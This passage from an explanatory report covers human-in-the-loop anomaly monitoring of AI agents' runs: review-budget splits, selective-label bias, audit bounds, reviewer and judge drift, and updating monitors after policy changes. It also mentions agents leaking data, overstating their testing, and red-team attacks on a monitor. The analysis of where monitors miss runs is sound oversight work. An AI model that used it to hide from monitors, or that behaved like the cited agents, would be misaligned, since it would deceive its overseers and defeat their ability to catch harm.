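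Counting the anomalies a detector finds can hide the fact that nearly all of them are of one kind. On a real ledger with about 280,000 postings and five kinds of planted anomaly, three detectors each put 98 anomalies in their top 100, but on average at least 95.8 of those were postings to accounts that nobody had used before. Gronewald and colleagues propose a score that credits each kind only up to its fair share of the budget, which is 20 finds here. The three detectors score at most 0.23 out of 1, while a detector with only 34 finds, spread over more kinds, scores at least 0.28.

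To vary the cases an analyst reviews, HiLAD takes the ten highest-scoring cases and computes a small set of regions, made up of the forest's leaves, that covers them all. It then picks three cases, starting with the highest score and preferring cases whose regions overlap least with those of the cases already picked. On most data sets, these batches contained more classes than the top three cases or three random cases from the top ten. The number of anomalies found stayed about the same. The class count seems to include classes of harmless cases, so some of the extra variety may not have helped the analyst.

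For agents, the rule would spread the day's reviews over several kinds of suspicious run with little downside. But it only chooses among runs that already score highly, so it wouldn't have helped with the four kinds that the auditor never saw.

### Spreading labels over all the data

A broader rule ignores the ranking and tries to cover the whole data set. *Deep Anomaly Detection under Labeling Budget Constraints* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea in SOEL (semi-supervised outlier exposure with a limited labeling budget). SOEL picks one case at random, then adds others at random, favoring those far from every case already picked. People label all the picked cases at once, and SOEL trains a neural network on those labels while guessing the labels of the remaining cases.

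A theorem explains why coverage should help. Suppose that every unlabelled case lies within a distance r of a labelled case of the same kind, concerning or harmless, and that the anomaly score changes by at most k per unit of distance. An unlabelled concerning case can then score at most k × r below its labelled neighbour, and an unlabelled harmless case at most k × r above its own. If every labelled concerning case scores at least 2 × k × r above every labelled harmless one, no unlabelled concerning case can score below an unlabelled harmless one.

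Li and colleagues compared SOEL with eight other methods. With 20 labels on each of 11 image data sets, SOEL reached an average AUROC of 0.843, compared with 0.783 for the next-best method. Methods that requested labels for the highest-scoring images reached about 0.775. SOEL stayed ahead as the budget grew to 160 labels, though the gains from extra labels shrank. With 10 labels on each of four tabular data sets, SOEL's average F1 was 0.78, compared with 0.75 for the next-best method.

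The theorem requires a labelled example near every concerning case, so reviewers must already have found every kind of concerning case. That was easier in SOEL's main tests, where 10% of the training cases were anomalies. In the running example, where 0.02% of runs are concerning, a random sample of 200 runs would have only a 4% chance of including at least one concerning run. Spreading the labels across dissimilar runs would improve those odds only if concerning runs look unusual.

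Das and colleagues later tested SOEL against HiLAD on seven data sets where anomalies were rarer, again with 10 labels each. HiLAD had the best F1 on six and SOEL on none. On records of network intrusions, the closest of the seven to agent monitoring, HiLAD scored 0.87 and SOEL 0.30. They also found an error in how Li and colleagues had implemented one of SOEL's rivals, which was meant to combine high scores with diversity but chose cases close together instead of far apart. All of these comparisons change the selection rule and the training method together, so they don't show which rule is better. For rare anomalies in tables of numbers, though, they support reviewing the top of a good ranking first.

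The rule for choosing what people review sometimes hardly matters. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) compared active and passive querying on 15 categories of images and found that the final AUROC didn't differ by more than 0.01 in any category. In one category, metal nuts, active querying reached its final score in four rounds instead of nine. The budget was large enough for people to correct all the detector's errors with either method. The company in the running example has about 1,000 false flags a day and 200 reviews, so its reviewers can't correct them all.

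### AI2's split budget and the reviewers' workload

AI2, the security system that Veeramachaneni and colleagues built in 2016, splits each day's reviews evenly between the users with the highest outlier scores and those its classifier rates most likely to be attackers. The classifier targets known kinds of attack, while reviewing outliers gives people some chance of finding new ones.

With 100 reviews a day for 12 weeks, outlier scores alone found 42 of 318 known attacks. AI2 found 143 when it started without labels and 211 when it started with 28 days of old labels. By the last week the two classifiers were almost equally good, so the old labels helped mainly in the earlier weeks. A company that is just starting to monitor its agents could get some of that benefit from past incident reports.

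The last week's results also show how much extra reviewing helped:

| Reviews a day | Attacks found by outlier scores alone | Attacks found by AI2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.6% | 34.2% |
| 100 | 5.3% | 63.2% |
| 200 | 7.9% | 86.8% |
| 500 | 28.9% | 89.5% |
| 1,000 | 73.7% | 94.7% |

The percentages fit a total of 38 attacks that week. Doubling the reviews from 100 to 200 found nine more attacks, and increasing them to 1,000 found only three more. At two minutes each, 200 reviews take one person most of a working day, and 1,000 would take five people. The gains will level off at different points for different companies, but a company can plot the same curve from its own records before hiring reviewers.

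### Choosing while runs are still arriving

So far we have assumed that the monitor can compare all the day's runs before choosing which ones people review. Cacciarelli and Kulahci call the closest equivalent for live data "best-out-of-window" sampling, where the program collects a batch, picks the best few cases, and moves on. HiLAD's streaming version uses 20 labels per window. At that rate, the company could spread its 200 daily reviews over ten windows of 10,000 runs each.

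In other settings, the monitor must decide immediately whether to send a run for review, because an agent may be waiting for permission or the company may not keep full logs. Cacciarelli and Kulahci compare this to hiring a secretary when each applicant needs an answer before the next one comes in. The simplest solution is a fixed threshold, but a busy morning can use up the whole day's review budget. Another is to select runs at random, with different probabilities. In an early version, a run at distance m from the boundary has a b / (b + m) chance of review, where b sets the overall rate. If b is 0.1, a run on the boundary is always reviewed, one at a distance of 0.1 has a 50% chance, and one at 0.9 has a 10% chance. As long as the budget doesn't run out, every run has a known chance of review, which is useful for measuring misses.

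Late verdicts cause a different kind of waste. Suppose the harmless nightly job puts 150 similar runs at the top of the list, and verdicts take a day to arrive. A monitor that keeps sending runs for review in the meantime may send all 150, although labels for the first few would have been enough. It could instead group similar runs, send two or three from each group, and hold the rest until those verdicts arrive.

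Some verdicts arrive long after the run, such as a customer's complaint about a leak that happened three weeks earlier. The company can use such a verdict only if it still has the run. HiLAD's streaming version keeps only the highest-scoring unlabelled cases in memory, which saves space but discards the runs that the monitor may have wrongly scored low.

### The runs that nobody reads

Suppose the reviewers read the top 200 runs every day and find 18 that are concerning. The monitor's record looks perfect because every concerning run the company knows about was near the top of the ranking. It looks perfect even though the monitor missed two concerning runs, and it would look the same if the monitor had missed 500.

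Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) defines it as a situation where an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone observes, and traces the machine-learning version to a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues. Medical researchers had described a similar problem in 1983, in which a test looks better or worse than it is because only selected patients get a definitive diagnosis. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other cases from credit, financial auditing and social media moderation.

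More labels of the same kind don't help. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) notes that without further assumptions such data cannot determine a model's average error. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that a common remedy, giving more weight to the kinds of case that people rarely label, requires every kind of case to have some chance of a label. If reviewers never open low-scoring runs, those runs have no labels to weight, and the monitor can only extrapolate from other runs.

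When a monitor blocks an action, reviewers can't check what the action would have done. Doctors have the same problem when they withdraw treatment and never learn whether the patient would have recovered. For these patients, *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) relies on experts' guesses, and evaluates them separately from patients whose outcomes are known. A company could likewise report its monitor's accuracy separately for blocked and completed runs.

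### Correcting the record with known probabilities

For completed runs, the company can solve the problem by giving every run a known chance of review, however small. It then counts each concerning run that reviewers find as 1 / π runs, where π was that run's chance of review. For example, a concerning run that had a 1 in 100 chance of review counts as 100 runs. On average, this gives the right total regardless of the scores.

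Suppose the company divides its 200 daily reviews between three bands of the ranking and gets these results over 30 days:

| Band | Runs a day | Reviews a day | Chance of review | Concerning runs found | Each stands for | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 150 | 150 | 100% | 420 | 1 | 420 |
| Middle | 5,000 | 30 | 0.6% | 1 | 167 | 167 |
| Rest | 94,850 | 20 | 0.02% | 0 | 4,743 | 0 |

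The top band contained 420 of the 421 known concerning runs, so its unweighted recall is 99.8%. The weighted total is 587 concerning runs, or about 20 a day, so the band's recall is closer to 72%.

Weighting removes the bias from this estimate, but the estimate is still very rough because it rests on so few finds. It would have been 14 a day with no finds in the middle band and 25 with two. A single find in the lowest band would have added 158 a day.

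SOEL uses a similar correction to estimate the share of anomalies in a data set. Its chance of picking each case for labelling is hard to calculate, so it estimates that chance by comparing how common each anomaly score is among the labelled cases and in the whole data set. This requires cases with the same score to have the same label. Li and colleagues checked this on two image collections. In one, none of 38 pairs with matching scores had opposite labels, and in the other, 3 of 21 did. Agents' runs could easily break the assumption, as in the earlier example of public and private pages. Fixing the chances in advance and recording them is safer.

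### What a clean audit can rule out

Suppose reviewers audit 20 random runs a day for 30 days and find nothing concerning in any of the 600. If a share q of all runs were concerning, the chance of finding none would be (1 − q)^600, which falls to 5% when q is about 0.5%. The audit therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, a share above about 0.5%. A company with 100,000 runs a day could still have about 500 concerning runs a day.

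After n clean audits, the upper bound on the rate of concerning runs is approximately 3 / n, here 3 / 600. To rule out more than 10 concerning runs a day, or 0.01% of traffic, the company would need 3 / 0.0001 = 30,000 clean audits. That would take more than four years at 20 audits a day, or 150 days if the reviewers did nothing else. Since the company has 20 concerning runs a day, 30,000 audits of all its traffic would find about six, so not all of them would be clean. To measure only the concerning runs it misses, the company should draw the audits from runs that nobody would otherwise read.

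These limits also assume that reviewers recognise every concerning run they read. If they notice only half, the limit from 600 clean audits rises from 500 concerning runs a day to 1,000. A language model could read 30,000 runs much faster than people can, but the limit would cover only the kinds of concerning run that the model recognises, and the model may well miss the same ones as the monitor.

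Audits are much better at revealing common problems than rare ones. If the monitor missed a behaviour that occurs in 1.8% of runs, as severe overselling did in Transluce's public data, 600 audits would find about 11 cases.

Compared with sampling evenly, sampling more heavily at middling scores can tighten the limit on missed runs in that band but weaken the overall guarantee. Suppose the company adds 30 reviews a day to the 20 audits. If it spreads all 50 evenly over the runs below the top 150, a clean month limits missed runs to 200 a day. If it puts the extra 30 in the middle band instead, as in the table above, a clean month limits that band to about 17 missed runs a day, but the lowest band could still contain about 470.

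The heavier sampling helps only if we make an assumption about the lowest band. If we assume that runs there are at most a tenth as likely to be concerning as runs in the middle band, the overall limit drops to about 45 a day. This assumption is reasonable if the score is reasonably accurate, but it would be wrong for harmful runs that look ordinary. The only way to check it is to keep auditing the lowest band.

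### Dividing 200 daily reviews

For the company in the running example, the split in the table is a sensible place to start:

- **150 reviews for the highest scores,** with at most 20 for any group of similar runs. Most concerning runs that anyone finds will come from here. The limit of 20 leaves room for other kinds once reviewers have seen enough of one.
- **30 random draws from the next 5,000 runs.** These runs are close to the boundary, so their labels help to improve the score, and because the draws are random they also measure misses.
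- **20 random draws from all the rest.** These will rarely find anything, but they would expose a common problem that the monitor ignores, and could be the first sign that the overseers' definition has reversed.

With this split, reviewers read only 150 of the top 200 runs. If the 18 concerning runs were spread evenly over those 200, four or five would go unread each day. Reviewers should probably see all three kinds of run in a mixed order, without the scores, so that they don't approve the audit runs without reading them carefully.

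If reviewers find nothing harmful in ranks 101 to 150 for a month, those 50 reviews would be more useful in the middle band. A new monitor has an untested ranking and few labels, so its first reviews should cover more varied runs and fewer from the very top. If a complaint reveals a harmful run that scored very low, the assumption behind the middle band is in doubt, and some of that band's 30 reviews should move to the rest of the runs.

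The base rate of concerning runs matters most. With 1,800 a day, reviewers would easily find examples, and it would make sense to use half the reviews for random audits that track whether the rate is rising or falling. If even one missed run could be disastrous, no way of dividing 200 reviews is good enough, and the company would have to block the dangerous actions before they happen.

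## Why overseers' definitions change, and how to detect it

The calculations so far assume that a run is either concerning or harmless and stays that way. But a reviewer may approve a run in March and object to an almost identical one in June. If the company trains its monitor on both labels, the labels partly cancel out. If it keeps only the newer label, the monitor may learn a mistake. The right choice depends on why the verdict changed.

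| Cause | Example | What the monitor should do |
|---|---|---|
| Overseers learn from cases | After reading several runs, they realise that they mind agents overstating how well they tested their work | Follow, if the new standard also makes sense on other runs |
| Policy or circumstances change | The team starts backing up its server every hour, so deleting old branches there is now harmless | Follow, from the date of the change |
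| Concerning runs become rarer or commoner | Serious cases almost stop, and reviewers start objecting to clumsy but harmless runs | Resist, unless the overseers decide to adopt the wider standard |
| Reviewers differ or tire | One reviewer counts a page behind a free login as public, and another does not | Resist tiredness, and have the overseers settle the disagreement |

Learning and new policies cause definition drift, while rare targets and tiredness cause rater drift. Most of the evidence on both comes from people judging chatbot answers, coloured dots, medical images or stars, rather than agents' runs.

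### Working out a standard by grading

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) gave nine people who build software on language models up to 40 minutes to write automatic checks for a model's output. The model had to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets, describe each in a sentence and leave out hashtags. The participants graded its answers with a thumbs up or down, and a tool called EvalGen chose the checks that best matched their grades.

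Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they met a new kind of bad answer, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift, in which people need criteria to grade answers but work out the criteria by grading. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it". Two others at first rejected any answer that contained something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the answers varied, they wanted to require only that most entries be proper nouns.

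That last change may have been good, if the first rule was too strict for its purpose, or bad, if the participants lowered their standard because the model kept failing it. Overseers who see agents take the same shortcut every day could lower their standards for the same reason.

One participant in the EvalGen study twice gave a bad grade to an answer they did not think was bad, to be consistent with their earlier grades. A monitor trained on those two labels would learn a standard the reviewer had already given up, and a consistency check would not detect the problem. It is therefore better to let reviewers change their old labels than to press them to be consistent. Several participants did change earlier grades, and were glad that EvalGen allowed it.

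Shankar and colleagues doubt that participants would have settled on fixed criteria with more time, because they were adapting their criteria to the model's outputs. The study can't confirm this, since it had only nine participants and one short task. But teachers often do something similar when grading, revising their marking scheme as they discover what students get wrong.

A later study, *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026), examined whether such changes are learning or overfitting, meaning that people fit their standard too closely to the few examples they saw. The participants were five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay people who had used a dietitian or tutor. Each wrote criteria for a chatbot's answers to three requests, first from the request alone and again after reading three answers.

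Some of the additions look like learning. One dietitian ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling after an answer recommended such diets. Others look more like copying. After an answer opened by calling a product a poor choice, one expert required answers to make clear right away whether a product was ideal. After reading the answers, the experts, the lay people and five language models doing the same exercise all wrote more similar criteria, often about features the answers happened to contain. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that people who see the same evidence tend to revise their beliefs in the same direction. They worry about this more for the experts, who started from professional knowledge, than for the lay people.

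The study couldn't show whether the revised criteria applied beyond the answers already reviewed, because nobody tested them on new ones. Overseers of agents can run this test with little effort. If they write a new rule after reading ten runs, they could apply it to 50 others and judge those runs themselves without looking at the rule's results. If they agree with the rule on 48 of them, they have probably learned something general, but if they disagree on 20, the rule fits little beyond the first ten runs.

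### Definitions that ought to differ

Two people can reach opposite verdicts on the same case and both be right. The *SNAD* astronomy project describes an anomaly as dependent on both the expert and the task. A specialist in supernovae (exploding stars) may overlook an odd feature in the light of a Cepheid (a kind of pulsating star) that a Cepheid specialist would notice immediately. The task matters too. Flares on small red stars are well known, and they were a by-product of the project's search for supernovae. In another search they were the target, and the project catalogued 134 of them.

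Artefacts, such as camera faults, are the clearest case. They made up 68% of the outliers in one of the project's early searches, and the astronomers wanted to be rid of them. Later the team searched for artefacts deliberately, to collect examples for training a filter. An image that deserved a thumbs down in the first search would have deserved a thumbs up in the second. Discoveries can also change what counts as an anomaly, because the project includes a rare type of object only while astronomers know of few examples.

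A company's agents may need separate definitions in the same way. Deleting a database is routine work in a test environment but not in the payments system. Pooling the labels from both teams would teach the monitor a compromise that suits neither. The company can keep the definitions separate by recording the team and task with each label.

Policies also change because people find a weakness. For example, when Anthropic responded to Apollo Research's attacks on the monitor, it also introduced new rules about where its coding agent may share sensitive material. The rules followed a staged test rather than a real leak, but they affect labels in the same way. A verdict on an upload from before the change may no longer be right.

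### When concerning runs become rare

People may also widen a category without deciding to. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed 21 students 1,000 dots one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. For one group, half the dots always came from the blue half of the range. For the other, that share fell in steps from 50% to 6% after the first 200 dots. By the end, the second group was calling dots blue that it had earlier said were not, mostly from the middle of the range. The first group's answers hardly changed.

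The effect is hard to suppress. It appeared even when the researchers told students in advance that blue dots would become less common, and also when the drop was sudden. In another version, with 91 students, the researchers told some to judge the same dot the same way each time, and also offered some of those $10 for being among the five most consistent. Judging by the coefficients of their statistical model, the instruction alone did not help, and the money reduced the effect by about 30%. When blue dots became more common instead, students called fewer of the ambiguous ones blue.

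Levari and colleagues found the same widening with more complex judgments. In one study, 48 students judged whether the people in 800 computer-generated faces were threats. As threatening faces became rare, the students called more of the neutral faces threatening. In another study, people played members of an ethics board and judged 240 research proposals. When clearly unethical proposals became rare, the participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

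*‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* (Speerforck, Jürgensen and colleagues, 2024) repeated the design with 240 short statements about a person's behaviour. As the share describing clear mental illness fell from 33% to 4%, students became more likely to call the remaining statements signs of illness. The effect was small, and with 138 students it only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.02).

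Other research suggests the opposite. People who search images for targets such as weapons in luggage tend to miss a larger share of them as they become rarer. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which the share of missed targets rose from 10% to between 30% and 40%, or more, solely because the targets were rarer.

Feedback seems to explain much of the contradiction. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) repeated the dot experiment online and analysed the answers of 51 people. Each person did it both with and without feedback, which told them after every dot whether they were right. When the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10%, people called more ambiguous dots blue without feedback and fewer blue with it. Lyu and colleagues think that people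 without feedback notice how often they are answering "no" and compensate, while people with feedback notice that most of their errors are now false alarms. In a second experiment, with rounded and bumpy shapes, people who did the feedback version first did not widen the category afterwards.

The widening is less reliable in realistic tasks. According to Caruso and colleagues, people who looked for road hazards or cancerous blood cells without feedback did not consistently widen their judgment when targets became rare. The blood-cell study, *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, tested both experts and novices, and neither group shifted significantly. In *Hip fracture or not?*, novices reported fractures more readily when fractures were rare, while experts reported them more readily when they were common, though the difference between the groups was only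 just significant.

People who review agents' runs are like the people in the experiments who got no feedback, because usually nobody knows the right answer better than the reviewer does. Suppose the company's monitor puts 18 concerning runs among the 200 that people read each day (9%), and the company then improves its agents until only two a day remain (1%). The reviewers may start to object to borderline runs that they used to pass. This is an inference, because none of the experiments tested people who review agents. The results from medical images also suggest that trained reviewers may resist the effect.

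If it does happen, a feedback loop would make it worse. The monitor would learn from the new labels and rank similar borderline runs higher, so they would take the places on the list that serious cases used to fill. The number of concerning verdicts would stay about the same, and the company might conclude that its agents had not improved. Levari and colleagues raise the possibility that organisations fighting social problems fail to notice their own success in this way.

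The reviewers are influenced by the share of concerning runs among those they read. A better ranking raises that share, from about 2% to 9% in the running example. If reviewers respond as participants did in the dot experiment, this increase could narrow their standard. The direction of any drift therefore depends on whether the company has improved its agents or its monitor.

Widening a standard is sometimes reasonable. Levari and colleagues point out that a shopper may accept speckled bananas when yellow ones run out, but a police officer should not start treating jaywalking as assault because violent crime has fallen. A company that has eliminated serious leaks may reasonably turn to untidy work. Its overseers should make that decision openly, because otherwise the monitor will learn the wider standard from their labels without anyone having chosen it.

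### Reviewers who disagree or tire

In the study by Shankar and colleagues, all nine participants had a rule against hashtags, but they interpreted it differently. One didn't want the model to extract "Nike" from "#Nike" at all, while another wanted "Nike" without the hashtag sign. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the sign and so matched only the second person's grades. More grades would not have helped the first person, because every check EvalGen had generated used the second person's interpretation.

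How to resolve a disagreement between reviewers depends on its cause. If one reviewer knows something the other doesn't, as with the Cepheid specialist, the company should send such runs to the person who knows. If both know the facts but read the policy differently, the overseers have to choose a reading and write it down. Averaging the labels would leave the monitor uncertain, even though adding one sentence to the policy could resolve the question.

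Tired reviewers usually need rest more than a clearer policy. The Claude Code testers who let dangerous commands through more often late in a session presumably hadn't changed their minds about what was dangerous. A company can check for this pattern by comparing verdicts from the start and end of each shift, if it shuffles the order of the runs. If reviewers always start with the top-ranked runs, the later ones are less concerning, so a fall in flags doesn't show that reviewers are tired.

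### Four tests that separate the causes

Blind re-review is the most direct test. The company takes runs that people judged months ago, removes the dates and old verdicts, and mixes them into today's queue. The runs have not changed, so a systematic change in the verdicts must come from the reviewers or the policy they apply.

Re-reviewing old runs can mislead if the company picks only runs that reviewers had judged harmless. Those verdicts can change only to concerning, so ordinary inconsistency would look like a broader definition of concerning behavior. The sample has to include old runs regardless of their verdict. If the definition hasn't changed, about as many runs should then move from harmless to concerning as from concerning to harmless.

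A fixed reference set contains runs whose verdicts the overseers have agreed on, and every reviewer regularly judges a few of them. It can reveal slow drift that a comparison with last month would miss. If reviewers object to two more runs in every hundred each month, no single month's change stands out, but after a year the gap from the agreed verdicts is 24 percentage points. The set should contain many borderline runs, since answers in the dot experiments changed mainly in the middle of the range. A random sample of the company's traffic would be almost useless because nearly all of it is plainly harmless.

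Overlapping reviews, in which two or more people independently judge the same run, show whether one reviewer has moved or all of them have. Simple agreement is a poor measure when most runs are harmless. Suppose two reviewers each call 9% of runs concerning and agree on 92% of all runs. That sounds good, but it means that the second confirms only five of every nine runs that the first calls concerning. If each had handed out verdicts at random at the same rate, they would still have agreed 0.91² + 0.09² = 83.6% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

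κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.92 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836) ≈ 0.51.

A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean no more agreement than expected by chance. Comparing reviewers' judgments of the same items can't detect a change that all the reviewers share. If reviewers do broaden a definition when examples of it become rare, the change may well affect everyone who reads the same queue.

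Dated policy versions partly fill that gap. For each label, the company records the reviewer's name and the version of the written policy that applied. If verdicts change abruptly on the day a new version takes effect, the overseers probably intended the change. To check, the company can have reviewers judge the same old runs under the old policy text and, some weeks later, under the new one. If reviewers return to their old verdicts under the old text, the policy caused the change. If they give the new verdicts under both texts, their own standard has changed.

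It is harder to tell whether the overseers have learned something or are reacting to concerning runs becoming rarer, because both change the verdicts on old runs without any new policy. The company can show the overseers the runs whose verdicts changed and ask why. If they are willing to write their reason into the policy, the change becomes a definition. The company could also put known concerning runs back into the queue for a week or two, to restore their earlier share. If the overseers then return to their old verdicts on the borderline runs, rarity is the likely cause. The dot experiments suggest that this test might work, but it is untested on agents' runs.

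### An example: concerning verdicts double

In March, the company's reviewers call 18 of their 200 daily runs concerning, or 9%. In June, they call 36 concerning, or 18%. To find out why, the company randomly picks 400 of the runs that people reviewed in March. Reviewers had called 36 of these concerning. The company adds 20 of the 400 to each day's queue, unmarked, for 20 working days.

| Result | March runs, March verdicts | March runs, June verdicts | June runs, June verdicts |
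|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewers did not change | 9% | 9% | 18% |
| Only the reviewers changed | 9% | 18% | 18% |
| Both changed | 9% | 13.5% | 18% |

The first two columns of percentages cover the same runs, so the difference between them is the part of the rise due to the reviewers. The reviewers are the same in the last two columns, so that difference is the part due to the runs. In the bottom row, each part accounts for 4.5 of the 9 points.

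If the reviewers did not change, the agents may not have changed either, because the monitor may have learned to select more concerning runs for review. The company can test this by having a saved copy of March's monitor choose 200 of June's runs for people to review. If they find about 18 concerning runs, the agents are probably behaving as before and the new monitor ranks runs better. If they find about 36, the agents have changed.

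Re-reviewing more old runs makes it easier to tell a changed standard from chance. Suppose the company re-reviews only 50, and seven verdicts change, six towards concerning and one towards harmless. If the standard had not changed, each changed verdict would be equally likely to go either way, and at least six of seven would go towards concerning 8 times in 128, or about 6% of the time, so this result is weak evidence of a changed standard. With 400 runs, a rise from 36 to 72 concerning verdicts might consist of 42 changes towards concerning and six towards harmless, a split that would almost never happen by chance.

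If the overseers' standards have changed, the company should next check when the rise began. If it began when a new policy took effect on 1 May, the company should update the monitor to match the policy. If it began in a month with no new policy, the company should hold back the new labels until the overseers have looked at the borderline runs.

### Watching for drift continuously

A one-off comparison takes weeks, so a company may prefer a test that runs all the time. But repeating an ordinary statistical test every day produces false alarms. If each run has a 5% chance of a false alarm, hundreds of runs will probably produce at least one.

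*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) presents a test that people can check as often as they like. It is designed for software that a language model evaluates, where a fall in scores means either that the product got worse or that the company supplying the judging model changed it. Because the judge is always a language model, the results apply most directly to the models that many companies use to screen agents' runs before people see them.

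The method starts with a set of anchors, which are old items with fixed human scores. For every five new items, the current judge also rescores one anchor chosen at random. Changes in the product can't affect the anchors, so if the judge's scores on them move, the judge has changed. For each rescored anchor, let y be the judge's score and h the human one, both between 0 and 1. The gap between them, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, is

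g = (y − h + 1) / 2.

Let q be the average of g over all the anchors when monitoring began. The test works like a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the judge has become harsher. After each anchor, the program multiplies the money by

1 + λ × (q − g),

where λ is the size of the bet, which the program sets from earlier results only. A second gambler bets that the judge has become more lenient. If the judge has not changed, g equals q on average, so the bets are fair and the money should not grow. A theorem by the mathematician Jean Ville states that in a fair game of this kind, the chance of ever reaching B times the starting money is at most 1/B, however long the game goes on.

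Li's judge scored five qualities, such as helpfulness, which makes ten gamblers. To keep the total chance of a false alarm at or below 10%, each gambler's chance of causing one must be at most 1%, so the alarm sounds when any gambler's money reaches 100. Suppose q is 0.5, λ is 1 and the judge's scores drop by 0.2. Each anchor then gives a g of about 0.4 and multiplies the money by 1.1. The money passes 100 after 49 anchors, or about 245 new items.

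A separate test monitors the scores of new items for signs that the product is getting worse. If only that test raises an alarm, Li's rule attributes the change to the product. If the anchor scores trigger an alarm first, or within a set number of items afterwards, the rule attributes the change to the judge. The waiting period is necessary because a harsher judge also lowers the scores of new items, which may set off the product alarm before the judge has scored enough anchors to trigger the other one.

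Li tried this on assistants' answers and on summaries, in streams of 1,200 items with a change after the first 300. When a newer Gemini model replaced the judge, the test detected the change in all 60 streams of answers and 50 of 60 streams of summaries. The product alarm never went off, but this was an easy case, because the alarm responds only to falling scores and the newer model was more lenient.

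A stricter scoring prompt was a better test because it did lower the scores. With a waiting period of 300 items, the rule reported the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 streams of answers and in all 120 streams of summaries. With a waiting period of 50 items, it wrongly reported the product as the cause in 29 of the 120 streams of answers. In half of these streams, the product had also become worse. The rule reports only the judge in such cases, so someone has to check the product again once the judge is fixed.

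With too few anchors, Li's rule can misidentify what changed, which is worse than a slow alarm. In an experiment that artificially lowered the judge's scores, Li used 50 anchors instead of 200 and rescored one for every 20 items instead of every five. The rule then wrongly identified the product as the cause in 98 of the 120 streams of answers where the judge had changed. When nothing had changed, an ordinary test repeated after every anchor gave a false alarm in 75% of streams, compared with 3% for Li's.

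The test took a median of about 500 items to detect the new Gemini model, which is about seven minutes of traffic for a company that screens 100,000 runs a day with a language model. Detection is harder with human reviewers. At one anchor for every five ordinary runs, about 33 of their 200 daily reviews would be anchors, and they would see each of 200 anchors again roughly every six days. They would soon recognise the anchors and repeat their old answers from memory. A company would need a much larger set of anchors or fewer repeats, and would detect a change more slowly. Verdicts of concerning or harmless also contain less information than Li's graded scores.

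The method assumes that the human scores on the anchors are still right. When the overseers adopt a new definition, a reviewer who applies it correctly will disagree with the old scores and appear to have drifted. The overseers therefore have to rescore the anchors each time they change the policy and restart the test with the new scores.

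## Keeping a monitor in step with a changed definition

If a company decides that its agents may no longer delete branches on the shared server, its monitor may still treat those deletions as harmless for months. A monitor that learns from feedback can adjust to the change only through new labels, and reviewers mostly label the runs that the monitor shows them, which may include few of these deletions.

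### How harmless labels hide a later change

Siddiqui and colleagues use an update in which each harmless label raises the weights of the edges that a run crosses in the forest. A run looks less suspicious when its weights have a higher total. Suppose all runs that delete old branches on the shared server cross the same four edges. Every weight starts at 1 and the learning rate is 1, so each of these runs starts with a total of 4. Each day reviewers read the 200 runs with the lowest totals, and the 200th has a total of 10.

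One day in March, reviewers read 30 of these deletions and call them all harmless, because the team backs up the server every hour. The program then raises each of the four weights from 1 to 31, so their total rises from 4 to 124. The deletions disappear from the list, as the company wants.

In June the team stops the hourly backups, and the overseers decide that the same deletions are now concerning. Bringing the total below 10 would take 29 "concerning" labels, since 4 × (31 − 29) = 8. But nobody opens these runs any more, so nobody labels them and the total stays at 124.

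A monitor whose reviewers read from the top of the list adapts quickly on its own when the standard is relaxed, but hardly at all when it becomes stricter. If the overseers decide that a kind of run they once considered concerning is harmless, those runs are already at the top, and reviewers reject them the next morning.

The hinge loss in HiLAD, the system by Das and colleagues, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A harmless label stops affecting the weights once its run scores below the cut-off, so a single concerning label could raise the deletions' scores again. It would probably raise them only to about the cut-off, because above that point the 30 old labels count again. If the cut-off is at the top 3% of runs, the deletions end up near rank 3,000, but reviewers read only 200. The first concerning label would still have to come from outside the list.

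### Random audits and deliberate re-queries

Suppose agents make 500 of these deletions a day. If reviewers also audit 20 random runs a day from the 94,850 lowest-ranked ones, they will find a deletion about every nine or ten days. They have about a 96% chance of seeing at least one within a month, so the overseers would probably learn of the problem fairly soon. At the same rate, however, collecting the 29 labels that the update needs would take about nine months, so these audits are useful for detecting the problem but too slow for fixing the monitor.

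The company can fix this with a deliberate re-query, sending runs of one kind to reviewers whatever their scores. On the day the policy changes, someone searches the logs for deletions on the shared server and puts 30 of them in the queue. Reviewing them takes an hour, at two minutes each. The 30 concerning labels cancel the 30 harmless ones, the four weights return to 1, and the deletions rank near the top again.

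That works when somebody knows what changed, but if the overseers' standard has shifted gradually, nobody knows what to search for. The company can then take the groups of runs with the most "harmless" labels and show reviewers two new runs from each group every month. For 50 groups, that is 100 reviews a month, or half a day's work. These reviews cover the groups where old labels have kept runs from reaching reviewers. Runs that scored low from the beginning still depend on the random audits.

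A rule for choosing which runs to label may also need resetting after a change. Cacciarelli and Kulahci warn that drift can alter the scale of the measure a program uses to pick cases to label, so a method built for a stable data stream may do badly when the stream changes.

### HiLAD's drift detector

HiLAD's streaming version, which takes in data one window at a time, has a test for drift. It treats the leaves of each tree as the bars of a histogram. When the program builds a tree, it records what share of the data falls into each leaf. It computes the shares again for each new window and measures the difference by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

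KL = sum over all leaves of p × ln(p / q),

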